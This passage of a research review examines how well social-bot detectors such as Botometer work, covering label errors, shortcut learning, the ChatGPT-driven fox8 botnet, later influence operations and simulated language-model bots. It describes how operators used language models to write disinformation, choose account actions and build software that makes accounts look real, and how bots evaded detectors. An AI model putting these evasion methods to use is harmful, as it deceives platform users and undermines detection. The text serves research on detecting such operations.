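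Hays and colleagues assumed that the labels in the datasets were correct. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that many are wrong. The largest group of "bots" in Botometer's 2019 training data came from the accounts caught with decoys, which the original researchers called "content polluters" without claiming that they were automated. Other accounts were labelled bots because they took part in "follow trains", in which political activists follow each other to gain followers.

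Wrong labels lower test scores even if the detector is right. If a fifth of the accounts labelled as bots in a dataset are people, a perfect detector will have a measured recall of only 0.80. Datasets made under different definitions of a bot will also seem to require different detectors, even if the accounts themselves don't differ.

Gallwitz and Kreil then checked by hand the accounts that Botometer flagged. In May 2019 they ran it on 521,991 followers of German political parties, and 51.8% scored above the high threshold that an earlier study had used to class 9.9% of such followers as bots. They took 109 of these accounts at regular intervals from the ranked list, read their posts and looked for unusual timing, and found no social bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had posted only once, and long inactivity seemed to be another common reason for a high score. When they opened a new account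 and posted one tweet, Botometer gave it nearly the maximum score.

A detector trained on purchased followers would make this kind of mistake, because those followers differed from real accounts mainly in their low activity. Botometer's training data included purchased followers among many other bots, but Gallwitz and Kreil did not test whether they caused the mistakes.

The hand check is weaker evidence about fake followers than about political bots that post often. Most of the followers bought in 2013 had posted only from Twitter's own website, if at all. An examiner looking for signs of automated posting would have cleared them, because a fake follower with one tweet looks the same as a person who lost interest. Also, even with no bots found among the 109 accounts checked, the true share could be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level, or about 7,300 of the 270,572 flagged accounts.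 Gallwitz and Kreil are therefore too confident in their best guess of zero, though even the upper figure is far below the 83,000 bots implied by the earlier study's percentage.

Gallwitz and Kreil's second sample avoids the problem of idle accounts. It came from a list shared by another team, which had used Botometer to flag 197,971 accounts that tweeted about vaccines. Of the 121 sampled accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 showed no signs of automation, and many of these belonged to doctors and researchers using their real names. The other five were partly or wholly automated but harmless. Counting all five as bots, precision was about 4%. If the 11 sampled accounts that had since disappeared were also bots, it was 12%.

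Cresci and colleagues reply that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their labelling criteria within the study and counted some partly automated accounts as human. In the first sample, for example, a local party branch posted through Facebook and Instagram, and six people had let a game post to their accounts. Counting all seven as bots would raise precision from zero to only about 6%. Cresci and colleagues' objection to tests on public figures, whose staff often run their accounts, is stronger. Botometer misclassified 47% of the members of the US Congress in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that its developers had added these accounts to the training data in the meantime.

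An account's score can also change while its owner stays the same. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tracked the Botometer scores of 4,134 accounts from three sets of verified bots and two of verified humans, and found that the scores varied over time with the accounts' activity. They concluded that researchers who rely on Botometer usually mistake many people for bots, and many bots for people, without noticing. Botometer made these errors even though it had been trained on some of the accounts they tested. Giroux, Gangani and colleagues (2025) note in *Unmasking Social Bots* that different detectors often disagree about the same account.

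These errors also make it hard to measure whether bots are becoming more common. Gallwitz and Kreil call it circular to count flagged accounts, because the choice of threshold already assumes how many bots there are. There is a way out if the detector's error rates are known:

share of bots = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.80 flags 10% of accounts. If it wrongly flags 5% of people, 6.7% of the accounts are bots, but if it wrongly flags 10%, none are. Researchers must therefore measure the error rates on the population they are studying, because the cross-dataset tests show that taking them from a benchmark is risky.

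### Lower scores without new bots

In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2026) made detectors perform worse without introducing new bots. They studied shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that happens to correlate with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. They created such clues by choosing which accounts to train on, rather than looking for them in existing datasets.

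In one version they trained a detector on bots with positive posts and people with negative posts. They then tested it on two other selections from the same dataset. In the balanced test, tone had no connection with the label, and in the reversed test the bots were negative and the people positive. The detector used RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into numbers, with a small classifier on top. These are its accuracies when tone was the clue:

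| Dataset | Balanced test: ordinary training | Balanced test: biased training | Reversed test: ordinary training | Reversed test: biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 data (purchased followers) | 0.955 | 0.780 | 0.945 | 0.565 |
| 2017 data | 0.900 | 0.625 | 0.884 | 0.287 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.685 | 0.523 | 0.682 | 0.051 |

With an accuracy of 0.051, the detector was wrong about 95% of the accounts, so it had learned to recognise tone and almost nothing else. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with emotions, topics and personal values as the clue. Averaged over all of them, accuracy fell by 17% of its original value in the balanced tests and by 50% in the reversed ones. It fell nearly as much for detectors that also used the follow network.

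Biased training reduced accuracy least on the purchased followers. When topic was the clue, accuracy in the balanced test fell only from 0.973 to 0.962. The detector may have learned something sound, but the dataset also contains other strong clues. Its humans were mostly Italians, many of them tweeting about an election, so language alone might separate much of the data, which would make topic less useful to the detector.

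The experiment shows how large a drop in performance the selection of accounts can cause, but it does not measure how much selection contributed to any real drop. Zheng and colleagues made the link between tone and label as strong as possible, and found that topics in the actual 2017 data hardly differ between bots and people. The detector's confidence scores did not reveal its errors. In one reversed test, 946 of its 1,002 predictions had a confidence above 0.9, although nearly all the predictions were wrong.

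### Telling the causes apart

Detectors also fail when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same age, so changes in bots over time may not explain all of the drop in performance on newer ones. These failures don't show that bots stayed the same, and operators had good reasons to change them.

An experiment could separate the effects by varying the time and the source of the bots independently. Suppose researchers train a detector on followers from two sellers and on people recruited by a fixed method. They then buy new followers from the same sellers and from others, both immediately and five years later, and measure recall. These results are invented:

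| | Same sellers | Other sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 95% | 75% |
| Year 5 | 60% | 55% |

The fall from 95% to 75% in the first year can't come from a new generation of bots, so it measures how narrow the training data were. The fall from 95% to 60% with the same sellers is evidence that their product changed. Comparing only the first cell with the last would show a 40-point drop, but not how much of it was due to each cause.

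The researchers would also need to recruit new people by the same method in year 5 and report false alarms separately, in case ordinary users had changed. The features would have to mean the same thing in both years, but Twitter's changes to its data sometimes prevented this. A second detector, trained and tested on year 5 accounts, would show whether the features could still separate bots from people.

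Existing data allow a rough test of whether bots changed. Researchers could train a detector on fake followers from two of the three 2013 sellers, then test it on followers from the third and on those that Botometer's developers bought later. Both tests would use unfamiliar sellers, but only the second would involve a later purchase. Researchers could repeat this, leaving out each 2013 seller in turn. Three rounds are few, so only a large and consistent gap between the two tests would point to a change over time.

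## How did detectors do on language-model accounts found on real platforms?

In the tests so far, the detectors failed on bots that predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The main evidence on accounts that used a large language model comes from a single Twitter botnet, fox8, which Yang and Menczer described in 2023. Before that, researchers had a collection of only 23 accounts whose operators openly said that GPT-2 or simpler programs wrote the tweets.

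### How fox8 came to light

ChatGPT refuses some requests with a standard message that often includes the words "as an AI language model". If a bot posts the model's output without checking it, the refusal ends up on Twitter. Yang and Menczer searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for this phrase and found 12,226, posted by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged 76 to be people who were probably posting or retweeting ChatGPT's answers.

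Some of the other 24 accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets, took all their articles from publications such as Forbes, and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer collected every account in their search results that had linked to any of the three sites. These 1,140 accounts make up fox8. If 24% of all 9,112 accounts were bots, the total was about 2,200, and roughly a thousand likely bots outside fox8 were not studied. These are rough estimates because the 24% comes from a sample of only 100 accounts.

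These are the averages for the fox8 accounts:

| | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 74.0 | 36.7 |
| Friends | 140.4 | 236.6 |
| Tweets | 149.6 | 178.8 |
| Followers inside the botnet | 13.7 | 5.2 |
| Friends inside the botnet | 13.4 | 5.8 |

The last two averages should be equal, because each follow inside the botnet adds one to both totals. They probably differ because they leave out a few accounts.

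Most of the accounts were over seven years old, while the websites they promoted dated from February 2023. An account with 150 tweets in seven years has averaged fewer than two a month, so many of these accounts were probably idle until the operator began to use them, unless somebody had deleted their older tweets. The accounts' age had nothing to do with ChatGPT, and Yang and Menczer don't explain where the accounts came from. Katyal mentions a gray market in aged accounts, which is one possible source.

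Nearly all the accounts had a similar number of followers inside the botnet, whereas follower counts among ordinary users vary widely and are mostly low. Yang and Menczer concluded that the operator had engineered these connections. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to a particular other fox8 account was 0.2%, about 12 times the rate among the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

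Individually, the accounts looked much less suspicious. On average, 26% of their tweets were original posts, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. Many posted selfies the operator had stolen from Instagram and elsewhere, and most had a biography, often about cryptocurrency. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites. Yang and Menczer suspect that the same probabilities determined how often every account did each of these things.

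### What Botometer's failure shows

Yang and Menczer ran Botometer on the fox8 accounts. At their threshold of 2.5, recall was close to zero for the overall score and for each sub-score for a particular kind of bot. They are developers of Botometer, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) cites the fox8 study for the claim that methods based on account data, networks and basic content analysis are ineffective against sophisticated bots that use AI. But the study tested only one such detector, Botometer, on one botnet, and Botometer was trained before ChatGPT existed. The botnet's 1,140 accounts all seem to have had the same operator, so the result is little evidence of how Botometer would do on another operator's accounts. Its recall had already differed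 widely between the Rome and Amazon bots.

Recall can be this low even when no language model is involved. The LOBO models missed nearly all of the Talnts promoters when their training data contained nothing similar. Botometer's training data also contained nothing similar to Fox8. The Fox8 accounts' age, moderate follower counts and mixed activity might have been enough to evade the detector even if the operator had copied every tweet from real people. Yang and Menczer partly attribute the result to the accounts' human-like behavior.

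Nobody has tested whether the generated text mattered by comparing fox8 with a matched botnet that didn't use a language model. Researchers could simulate such a botnet by replacing the fox8 accounts' tweets with the repetitive text of older bots and keeping their profiles, connections and posting times. If Botometer caught, say, 60% of the altered accounts but none of the originals, ChatGPT's wording would have helped to hide them. If it caught none of either, the profiles and activity would have been enough to evade detection.

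The test also measured only recall, and at only one threshold. Yang and Menczer did not report Botometer's scores for people, so a lower threshold might have separated people from the language-model accounts. They did collect 1,140 human accounts, 285 from each of four older datasets, and published them with an equal number of language-model accounts as fox8-23. But the four older datasets had been used to train bot detectors, so Botometer may already have been trained on some of the human accounts.

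The human tweets in fox8-23 are years older than ChatGPT, so a language model is unlikely to have written any of them. But the two halves of the dataset also differ in date and subject, not only in who wrote the tweets. A classifier trained on it could do well by recognising tweets from 2023 or tweets about cryptocurrency.

### Looking for generated text

Yang and Menczer then tried two programs built to recognise text from language models. GPTZero gave probabilities near zero even for the tweets in which the bots had posted ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI's classifier, which scored text from 0 to 100, also failed when given all of an account's tweets combined. It did better on single tweets and gave the refusals very high scores, but its scores for the other fox8 tweets covered the whole range.

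The researchers therefore scored each tweet separately with OpenAI's classifier and averaged the scores for each account. The fox8 accounts averaged 57.7 (standard deviation 2.6) and the human accounts 48.6 (standard deviation 9.7). A threshold of 52.7 gave the best F1, 0.84.

The published F1 of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every account in the dataset would have given 0.67. If the scores in each group roughly follow a normal distribution, this threshold catches about 97% of the bots but also flags about 34% of the people, which matches the published F1. Yang and Menczer also chose the threshold on the same accounts they used to calculate F1, so even 0.84 may be slightly too high.

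They next tried the method on 4,000 Twitter accounts, drawn from a random sample of tweets from one week in May 2023. Of these, 3,870 were still accessible, and 1,986 had at least one recent English tweet that was not a retweet. The method flagged 815 of the 1,986, or 41%. A detector that wrongly flags a third of people would flag about 660 of these accounts even if people ran all of them.

Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores. Only a few looked suspicious, and they could not establish that a language model had written the tweets from those few. Many of the false alarms were accounts with only one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored over 60. Among accounts with at least four usable tweets, the average score did not differ significantly from that of the humans in fox8-23.

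The inspection is good evidence that most of the highest scores were false alarms, but weaker evidence about how many language-model accounts were in the sample, because the fox8 accounts did not have extremely high average scores. If the random accounts' scores varied about as much as those of the humans in fox8-23, the top 250 would all have scored above roughly 60. At least four fifths of the fox8 accounts scored less than that, so most bots like them would have been among the 565 flagged accounts that nobody inspected.

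OpenAI later withdrew its classifier because it was not reliable enough. In 2026, Trokhymovych, Menczer and colleagues tested newer detectors on fox8-23. They also trained their own on messages that language models had written to imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users. They scored each account by averaging the scores of its tweets.

| Text detector | AUC, single tweets | AUC, whole accounts |
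|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| Binoculars | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| GECScore | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| OSM-Det | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues' mBERT model | 0.720 | 0.989 |

Averaging helps because errors on individual tweets partly cancel out. With only 20 tweets per account, the mBERT model still reached about 0.97. It was not trained on any fox8 accounts, so it could not have learned from them to associate cryptocurrency tweets with bots. The botnet's generated text therefore contained usable clues, though the programs available in 2023 mostly missed them.

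Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their model may detect current bots less well, because fox8 used an early version of ChatGPT and its accounts were relatively easy to spot. In their own data, text from the larger of two language models was harder to detect. They also did not repeat the test on random accounts, where the earlier method had failed.

### Only careless operators

Any operator could have avoided the search that found fox8 by deleting tweets that contained "as an AI language model". For this reason, Yang and Menczer call the botnet "likely the tip of the iceberg", though their method cannot measure how common such accounts were. A more careful operator might also have made the follow network less regular.

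The same selection affects what the known tweets show about the operator's aims. Among the fox8 accounts' recent tweets, 1,205 revealed the language model, and 81% of these came from requests for harmful or hateful content. Another 12% came from requests for things the model could not do, such as opening a particular tweet to reply to it. ChatGPT would have answered harmless requests that it could fulfil, so the 81% doesn't mean that most of the operator's requests were for harmful or hateful content.

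However, Yang and Menczer chose the accounts based on their posts, not because a detector had missed them, so the selection does not explain Botometer's low recall.

### Networks found since

Investigators have since described several larger or more elaborate operations. Linvill and Warren's *Digital Yard Signs* (2024) and the security company Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) draw mainly on public posts on X. AI companies, which can also see what operators ask their models to do, described further cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). None of these investigators reports testing an account-feature detector on any of the networks in the table.

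| Network | Accounts | What the language model did | What is known about the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US election replies (Linvill and Warren) | 686 on X | Wrote replies | 24 followers on average, most of them apparently fake; first posts in 2024 |
| Pro-Trump replies (Alethea) | At least 400 on X | Wrote replies | Most registered in batches; stolen or reused photos |
| Political influence for hire (Anthropic, 2025) | Over 100 on X and Facebook | Wrote comments and chose when to like, share, comment or do nothing | A political persona for each account |
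| Fake news sites (Anthropic, 2026) | Over 250 commenters on X, plus about 70 accounts for the sites | Wrote and rewrote articles | Most commenters registered in June and July 2025 |
| Malaysian politics (Anthropic, 2026) | About 1,000 on X | Helped to build and run the software behind the accounts | A "warm-up" period before use |
| Campaign for the United Arab Emirates (Anthropic, 2026) | About 300 | Wrote briefings, reports and testimony | Posed as independent influencers |
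| Posts on US technology and tariffs (OpenAI) | Number not published | Wrote comments and made cartoons | Some linked accounts registered in late 2025, with few posts or followers |

The influence-for-hire case is the clearest example on real platforms of a model choosing an account's actions. Its operator asked Claude, Anthropic's model, whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, given the account's political persona. These decisions would affect the account's mix of activity and perhaps its timing, which a script had probably controlled in fox8. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic published no measurements of the accounts' behavior, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude's choices made them look more human than a script would have.

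A language model can also influence an account's behavior without making each decision. In the Malaysian case, the operator used Claude to develop software for making accounts look real for a while before they joined a campaign, and for regularly renewing their cookies and internet addresses. If such software works, it could change what a detector measures even when no model is running.

The two reply networks were cruder. The 686 accounts described by Linvill and Warren posted over 130,000 times, about 190 times each, and every post was a reply to someone else. They wrote about sports as well as politics, probably as camouflage, but never answered when people replied to them. The network described by Alethea also posted only replies, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original post, and almost entirely on weekdays between 8 AM and 8 PM Eastern time. According to The Insider, a later study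 found that a quarter of this network's posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, too fast for a person to type. A detector that used timing or the share of replies would have had plenty of evidence of automation, however natural the wording was.

Alethea did observe that generated text made one detection method less effective. Its software looks for accounts acting together and can easily match identical posts, but this network's posts expressed the same opinions in slightly different words. The software still found groups of accounts, mainly through their attributes and posting behavior, but the varied wording made the rest of the network harder to detect. Alethea sells the software and gives no figures for this effect, so the observation is only suggestive.

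X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during Alethea's investigation. OpenAI describes a set of linked accounts that X had apparently all suspended without OpenAI's help, though some of them had not posted any text from ChatGPT. Neither case shows how X detected the accounts.

Mistakes also helped investigators identify the models in the reply networks. Linvill and Warren found instructions to the model in some replies, and Alethea found an error message that it could reproduce with Google's Gemini. AI companies can detect operators without such mistakes, but only those who use their own models. The network that Linvill and Warren studied switched from an OpenAI model to Dolphin, which has fewer restrictions, in June 2024, and OpenAI could no longer have seen its requests after that.

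### The loss of Botometer and of data from X

Repeating the fox8 test on these later networks would be difficult, because Botometer stopped fetching accounts' recent activity on request when Twitter restricted data access in 2023. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) examined Botometer's logs and found that checks by ordinary users fell from about 520 a day in June 2023 to zero by early July. The change also hurt research, since 97.5% of the roughly 251 million queries Botometer received between September 2020 and June 2023 came from heavy users, whom Elmas identifies mainly as researchers and developers.

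The Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University, which runs Botometer, has since replaced it with Botometer X. According to the observatory's June 2024 notice, *Botometer X Python API*, the new tool's scores are calculated from data collected before June 2023. Accounts registered after that have no archived score, so Botometer X cannot score most of the accounts in the later networks whose dates are known.

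According to its catalog entry, Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* also offers new scores for data that users supply. In principle, researchers could use it to score fox8 accounts with altered text, since the fox8 data are public. For the later networks, they would first need to get the data from X. *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access* (Golland, Watteler and colleagues, 2026) traces how the platform's rules for developers changed. Yang and Menczer warned in 2023 that the loss of free access might make it impossible to replicate their analysis or find new bots of this kind.

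The restrictions also influence which detectors researchers build. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that platforms are making it harder to collect account features other than text. Their detector reads only messages, and they trained it on Reddit messages from before November 2018 and Telegram chats that they exported by hand. The move from account features to text therefore partly reflects which data researchers can still get, not only how well each kind of evidence works.

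## What do experiments that train on older bots and test on language-model accounts show?

The most direct experiment would train a detector on the followers that Cresci and colleagues bought in 2013 and the human accounts from the same study, then test it unchanged on accounts that use a language model. No known study does this. Researchers have mixed the purchased followers with other old bots, tested on simulated accounts, or used a language model to alter older bots. Some also trained their detectors on the new bots, so their scores do not measure how well a detector recognises kinds of bots it was not trained on.

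### Thirteen old datasets, then fox8

The closest experiment is by Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MGDIL*. They trained detectors on 13 datasets released between 2015 and 2019 and tested them, without retraining, on fox8, the botnet that used ChatGPT, and on TwiBot-20, whose accounts are older than ChatGPT. After duplicates and surplus bots were removed, the training set contained 29,478 people and 29,480 bots, including all 3,351 purchased followers, which made up 11% of the bots.

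The same cleaning reduced the human accounts in the fox8 data from 1,140 to 285. Yang and Menczer had taken 285 people from each of four older datasets, so the cleaning probably removed three of the four groups because they were also in the training data. With 1,140 bots and 285 people left, a detector that labels every account a bot is 80% accurate, and one that labels every account human is 20% accurate.

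| Detector | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on fox8 | Share of fox8 bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 60% | 25% | about 7% |
| Adaptive boosting | 71% | 27% | about 11% |
| Support vector machine | 57% | 31% | about 15% |
| Decision tree | 49% | 36% | about 22% |
| Neural network, profile data | 71% | 54% | varied between runs |
| Neural network, profile data and posts | 68% | 82% | nearly all |

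The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. The first four detectors, which use only profile data, labelled most of the fox8 bots as human. The first three also flagged only about 5% of the real people as bots, so they came close to labelling every account human. The first neural network averaged 54%, but the standard deviation over five runs was 23 points, so its success depended largely on chance.

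The detectors also did poorly on TwiBot-20. Labelling every account a bot would have scored 58%, so the random forest and the support vector machine had learned little that was useful on a new dataset, even one without language models. Adaptive boosting scored 71%, catching about 84% of the bots but also flagging nearly half of the people. On fox8 the same detector flagged hardly any accounts, so it missed most of the bots.

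These results agree with Botometer's near-zero recall on fox8 and extend that finding to other detectors. They cover the same botnet, so they are not independent evidence about other operators' bots.

The last row of the table comes nearest to the missing experiment. Qiao and colleagues trained this detector on just the 2015 and 2017 datasets because only those included posts. Purchased followers made up about 36% of the bots in its training data, and spambots made up the rest. Its accuracy was 82%, only two points better than always answering "bot". It caught almost every fox8 account but also flagged nearly nine out of ten people. Its human training accounts were mostly Italians interested in an election and people who had tweeted about earthquakes, so it may have treated anybody who wrote about other things as a bot.

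Qiao and colleagues also trained two detectors on the 2015 data alone, as the missing experiment would require. Both were graph neural networks, which combine an account's own features with those of the accounts it is linked to. The fox8 data do not include these links, so the team could test the detectors only on TwiBot-20, where they reached 60% and 63%.

The team's own detector, MGDIL, did far better. It is a small language model that reads a written summary of each account, and its training discourages it from relying on differences between datasets from different periods. Trained on the same old accounts and using only profile data, it was 90% accurate on fox8, which works out to catching about 88% of the bots and flagging almost no people. The same language model without that extra training averaged 36%.

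The fox8 bots could therefore be separated from these people using profile data, without any language-model accounts in the training data. The 90% may be somewhat too high, because Qiao and colleagues describe TwiBot-20 and fox8 together as their validation and test sets without saying which they used to choose the settings. The 285 people also probably all came from one older dataset, which may have made them easier to distinguish from the bots.

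### Detectors trained on TwiBot-22, tested on simulations

Real language-model accounts are hard to collect, so several teams have simulated them. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* that they trained ten detectors on TwiBot-22, a Twitter dataset from 2022, and tested them on four simulated botnets (OASIS, EvoBot, BotSim-24 and their own GraphMind). They do not describe retraining the detectors on the simulated bots.

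GraphMind is designed to make the bots' follow network look human. It first divides 1,000 bots into 50 communities of similar profiles and connects the bots within each community. Where no chain of follows links two bots, it uses a language model to propose one. To connect bot A to bot D, for example, the model might have A follow B, B follow C, and C follow D, with a reason for each step based on the profiles. Finally, the model estimates how close each pair is and chooses likes, comments and reposts to match. The test set combines these bots with 1,000 human accounts from TwiBot-20.

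These are the published accuracies by type of detector:

| Test set | Four detectors using profile data | One detector using posts | Five detectors using the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-22 | 67–78% | 70% | 74–82% |
| OASIS | 67–73% | 68% | 71–86% |
| EvoBot | 69–76% | 59% | 76–89% |
| GraphMind | 69–74% | 51% | 62–77% |

At face value, the detectors that use profile data did about as well on the simulated bots as on TwiBot-22 itself. The detector that reads posts did only about as well as guessing on GraphMind. The network detectors did better than the others on OASIS and EvoBot but lost most of that advantage on GraphMind. Bu and colleagues describe the results as a substantial decline, but they use as their baseline the much higher scores that detectors reach on cleaner datasets. Because these detectors were trained on TwiBot-22, their scores on TwiBot-22 are the fairer baseline.

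There are also serious problems with the numbers:

- The table leaves out BotSim-24 because all 20 of its published scores are identical to those in the original BotSim study, whose authors had trained the detectors on BotSim-24. They cannot also be the scores of detectors trained on TwiBot-22.
- Seven of the eight scores for profile-based detectors are the same on EvoBot as on GraphMind, although the bots are different.
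- A random forest has an accuracy of 73.4% and an F1 of 0.445 on OASIS, where half of the accounts are bots. To get 73.4% right, it must catch at least 47% of the bots, which gives an F1 of at least 0.64.

Because of the first problem, one of the four tests did not measure transfer. The other two problems make the results of the remaining three tests hard to trust, so this experiment is much weaker evidence than its design suggests.

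A second experiment in the paper is more informative, if its figures are sound. Bu and colleagues tested GraphMind with and without the two parts that plan follows and interactions. BotRGCN, one of the network detectors, was 88% accurate without either part, 80% with planned follows and 72% with both. The accuracy of two other network detectors fell by nearly as much. The language model was the same size throughout, so the decline was probably due to the planned follows and interactions rather than better writing.

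An operator might not manage this as easily. The team trained GraphMind on the follows and interactions of people in TwiBot-22, the same dataset from which the detectors supposedly learned what people look like, so the bots were in effect imitating the detectors' own human examples.

### Bots that adapt, on a platform built for research

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, tested two detectors, RFS and BotBuster, on bots that learn from experience. RFS is a random forest that uses profile and activity features, while BotBuster also analyses posts. They trained each detector separately on TwiBot-20, the 2017 data (which include the purchased followers), and the accounts that researchers caught with decoys in 2011. They then ran the detectors on the learning bots without retraining.

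The test accounts came from an experiment on DartPost, a social platform built for research. Over five days, 80 bots in four campaigns tried to persuade participants to adopt positions such as support for a wealth tax. Each campaign was controlled by a program that used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The program received rewards when bots gained human followers or changed the opinions of accounts around them, and penalties when a detector suspended a bot. At each step, the program could have a bot post, follow, like or do nothing, or it could bring in a reserve account.

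La Gatta and colleagues studied bots that adapt their behaviour to a detector, but they do not say that a language model wrote the posts or chose the actions. Their results therefore don't show what happens when a language model runs an account.

| Detector | Training data | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on DartPost | Bots caught | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster | TwiBot-20 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 60% | 49% |
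| BotBuster | 2017 data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 43% | 38% |
| BotBuster | 2011 data | 0.91 | 0.41 | 39% | 53% |
| RFS | TwiBot-20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 65% | 71% |
| RFS | 2017 data | 0.90 | 0.40 | 40% | 63% |
| RFS | 2011 data | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 100% |

The study does not report the shares of people flagged as bots, but they can be calculated from its other figures. RFS trained on the 2011 data flagged every account and had a precision of 0.513, so the test set must have contained about 156 accounts, made up of 80 bots and about 76 people. The published accuracies of the other five detectors fit the same total. The platform had 305 accounts, but only 86 of the 225 people recruited took an active part, so the team probably left out most of the inactive people.

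The detector that flagged every account had the highest F1, so F1 is a poor measure in this test. The two detectors trained on data with purchased followers had balanced accuracies of about 0.52 and 0.38. RFS did worse than guessing because it flagged a larger share of the people than of the bots.

One explanation is the platform, where every account was at most a few days old and started with only three to six connections on average. A detector that had learned to treat new, unpopular accounts as bots could have flagged the participants for those traits. A random forest trained on Twitter might well have failed here even if the bots had followed a fixed script.

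The bots had also trained against RFS, so they had learned to evade it in particular. That can't be the whole explanation, because BotBuster, which they had not trained against, also did poorly. La Gatta and colleagues did not run ordinary bots on DartPost for comparison, so their results can't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of the new platform.

### Why the drop on Chirper was so small

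An earlier study, *Are you in a Masquerade?* (Li, Yang and Zhao, 2023), seems to contradict all of this. The researchers collected tens of thousands of accounts from the all-AI platform Chirper and applied two feature-based detectors to them. The F1 of one detector fell from 0.757 to 0.708, and that of the other from 0.855 to 0.827. They concluded that existing methods still work on such bots, with a slight loss of performance.

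Li and colleagues do not say whether they trained the detectors on any Chirper accounts, only that the people and the traditional bots came from TwiBot-20. If they retrained the detectors with Chirper accounts, the small drops show that feature-based detectors can learn to recognise such accounts, but not that detectors trained only on older bots already do. A retrained detector would also have had an easy clue, because the people came from Twitter and the new bots from Chirper. Chirper opened in April 2023, so every account on it was created later than any account in TwiBot-20.

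It is also unclear whether the new bots replaced the traditional ones in the test or were added to them. This matters because a detector can miss every bot in a small group with little effect on its F1. Suppose a detector has a recall and a precision of 0.85 on 1,000 bots and 1,000 people. If 100 of the bots are then replaced by language-model accounts from Chirper and the detector misses all of them, its F1 falls by only 0.05, to 0.80.

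Even if the detectors were never retrained and were tested only on Chirper bots, differences between the accounts could well explain why the results differ from those on fox8. The fox8 accounts were old and posed as ordinary users, while the Chirper accounts had nobody to deceive. The Chirper accounts also often posted about the identity their creators had given them, and 58% of their posts shared a keyword with the profile description, compared with 10% for people and 33% for traditional bots in TwiBot-20. A detector that compared posts with profiles would have been more likely to flag them than the traditional bots.

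The Chirper result and the near-zero recall on fox8 measure different things. The first is an F1 score from an experiment with an unknown training set, and the second is recall on a botnet whose operators were trying to hide it.

### Altering old bots with a language model

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, used language models to rewrite the posts of existing bots in TwiBot-20 or change whom the bots followed. They report that this lowered the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. That figure matches the fall in one network detector's F1 from 0.766 to 0.539 when a model changed only the bots' follows, so it does not measure the effect of rewriting posts. Averaged over all the changes, accuracy fell by about 11% of its original value for one detector and about 8% for another.

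These losses are much smaller than those on fox8 or DartPost. Only the bots' posts and follows changed, while the people, the platform and the rest of each bot's profile stayed the same. The study therefore isolates the effect of a language model better than most, although the altered accounts never operated on a real platform.

### How BotSim-24 was built

BotSim-24 appears in several discussions of language-model bots, and its scores are easy to mistake for a test of old detectors. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BotSim*, a team that overlaps with the one behind MGDIL, built it from Reddit in roughly these steps:

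1. They collected a year of posts and comments, from June 2023 to June 2024, from six Reddit forums about news, and kept 1,907 accounts that they judged to be human.
2. They created 1,000 bots run by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each one a name, an age, an education, a location and political views.
3. They told the bots to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, and to discuss other news as cover. The bots could draw on articles from four news outlets and two fact-checking sites.
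4. They measured six statistics of the real users, such as the number of posts, the ratio of posts to comments and the number of forums used. A language model then produced similar values for the bots.
5. They let the model write the posts and comments and choose what to reply to.

The BotSim team then trained 11 detectors on one part of this dataset, which included examples of the simulated bots, and tested them on another part. The detectors that use profile data were 71% to 78% accurate, compared with 96% to 97% on the 2015 data with the purchased followers. One text detector scored 51%, and the network detectors scored between 73% and 90%.

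A detector that always answered "human" would have scored about 66%, so the profile data were of limited use even after training on these same bots. No choice of training data will help if bots and people have the same profile values. The failure on fox8 was of a different kind, because MGDIL found a useful difference in the profiles there.

But this disguise did not require a language model. The team measured how active real users were and gave the bots similar values. A short script could do the same by copying the statistics of randomly chosen users. The low scores of the profile-based detectors show that matching these statistics works against them.

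The network detectors score highly because of how the dataset was built. BotSim recorded the human accounts before its simulation began, so no person in the dataset ever replies to a bot, while every other kind of reply occurs. A network detector can use this gap to pick out bots, but the gap would not exist on a real platform where people answer them. When BotSim reversed some of the links to imitate replies from people, the scores of its two best detectors at first fell.

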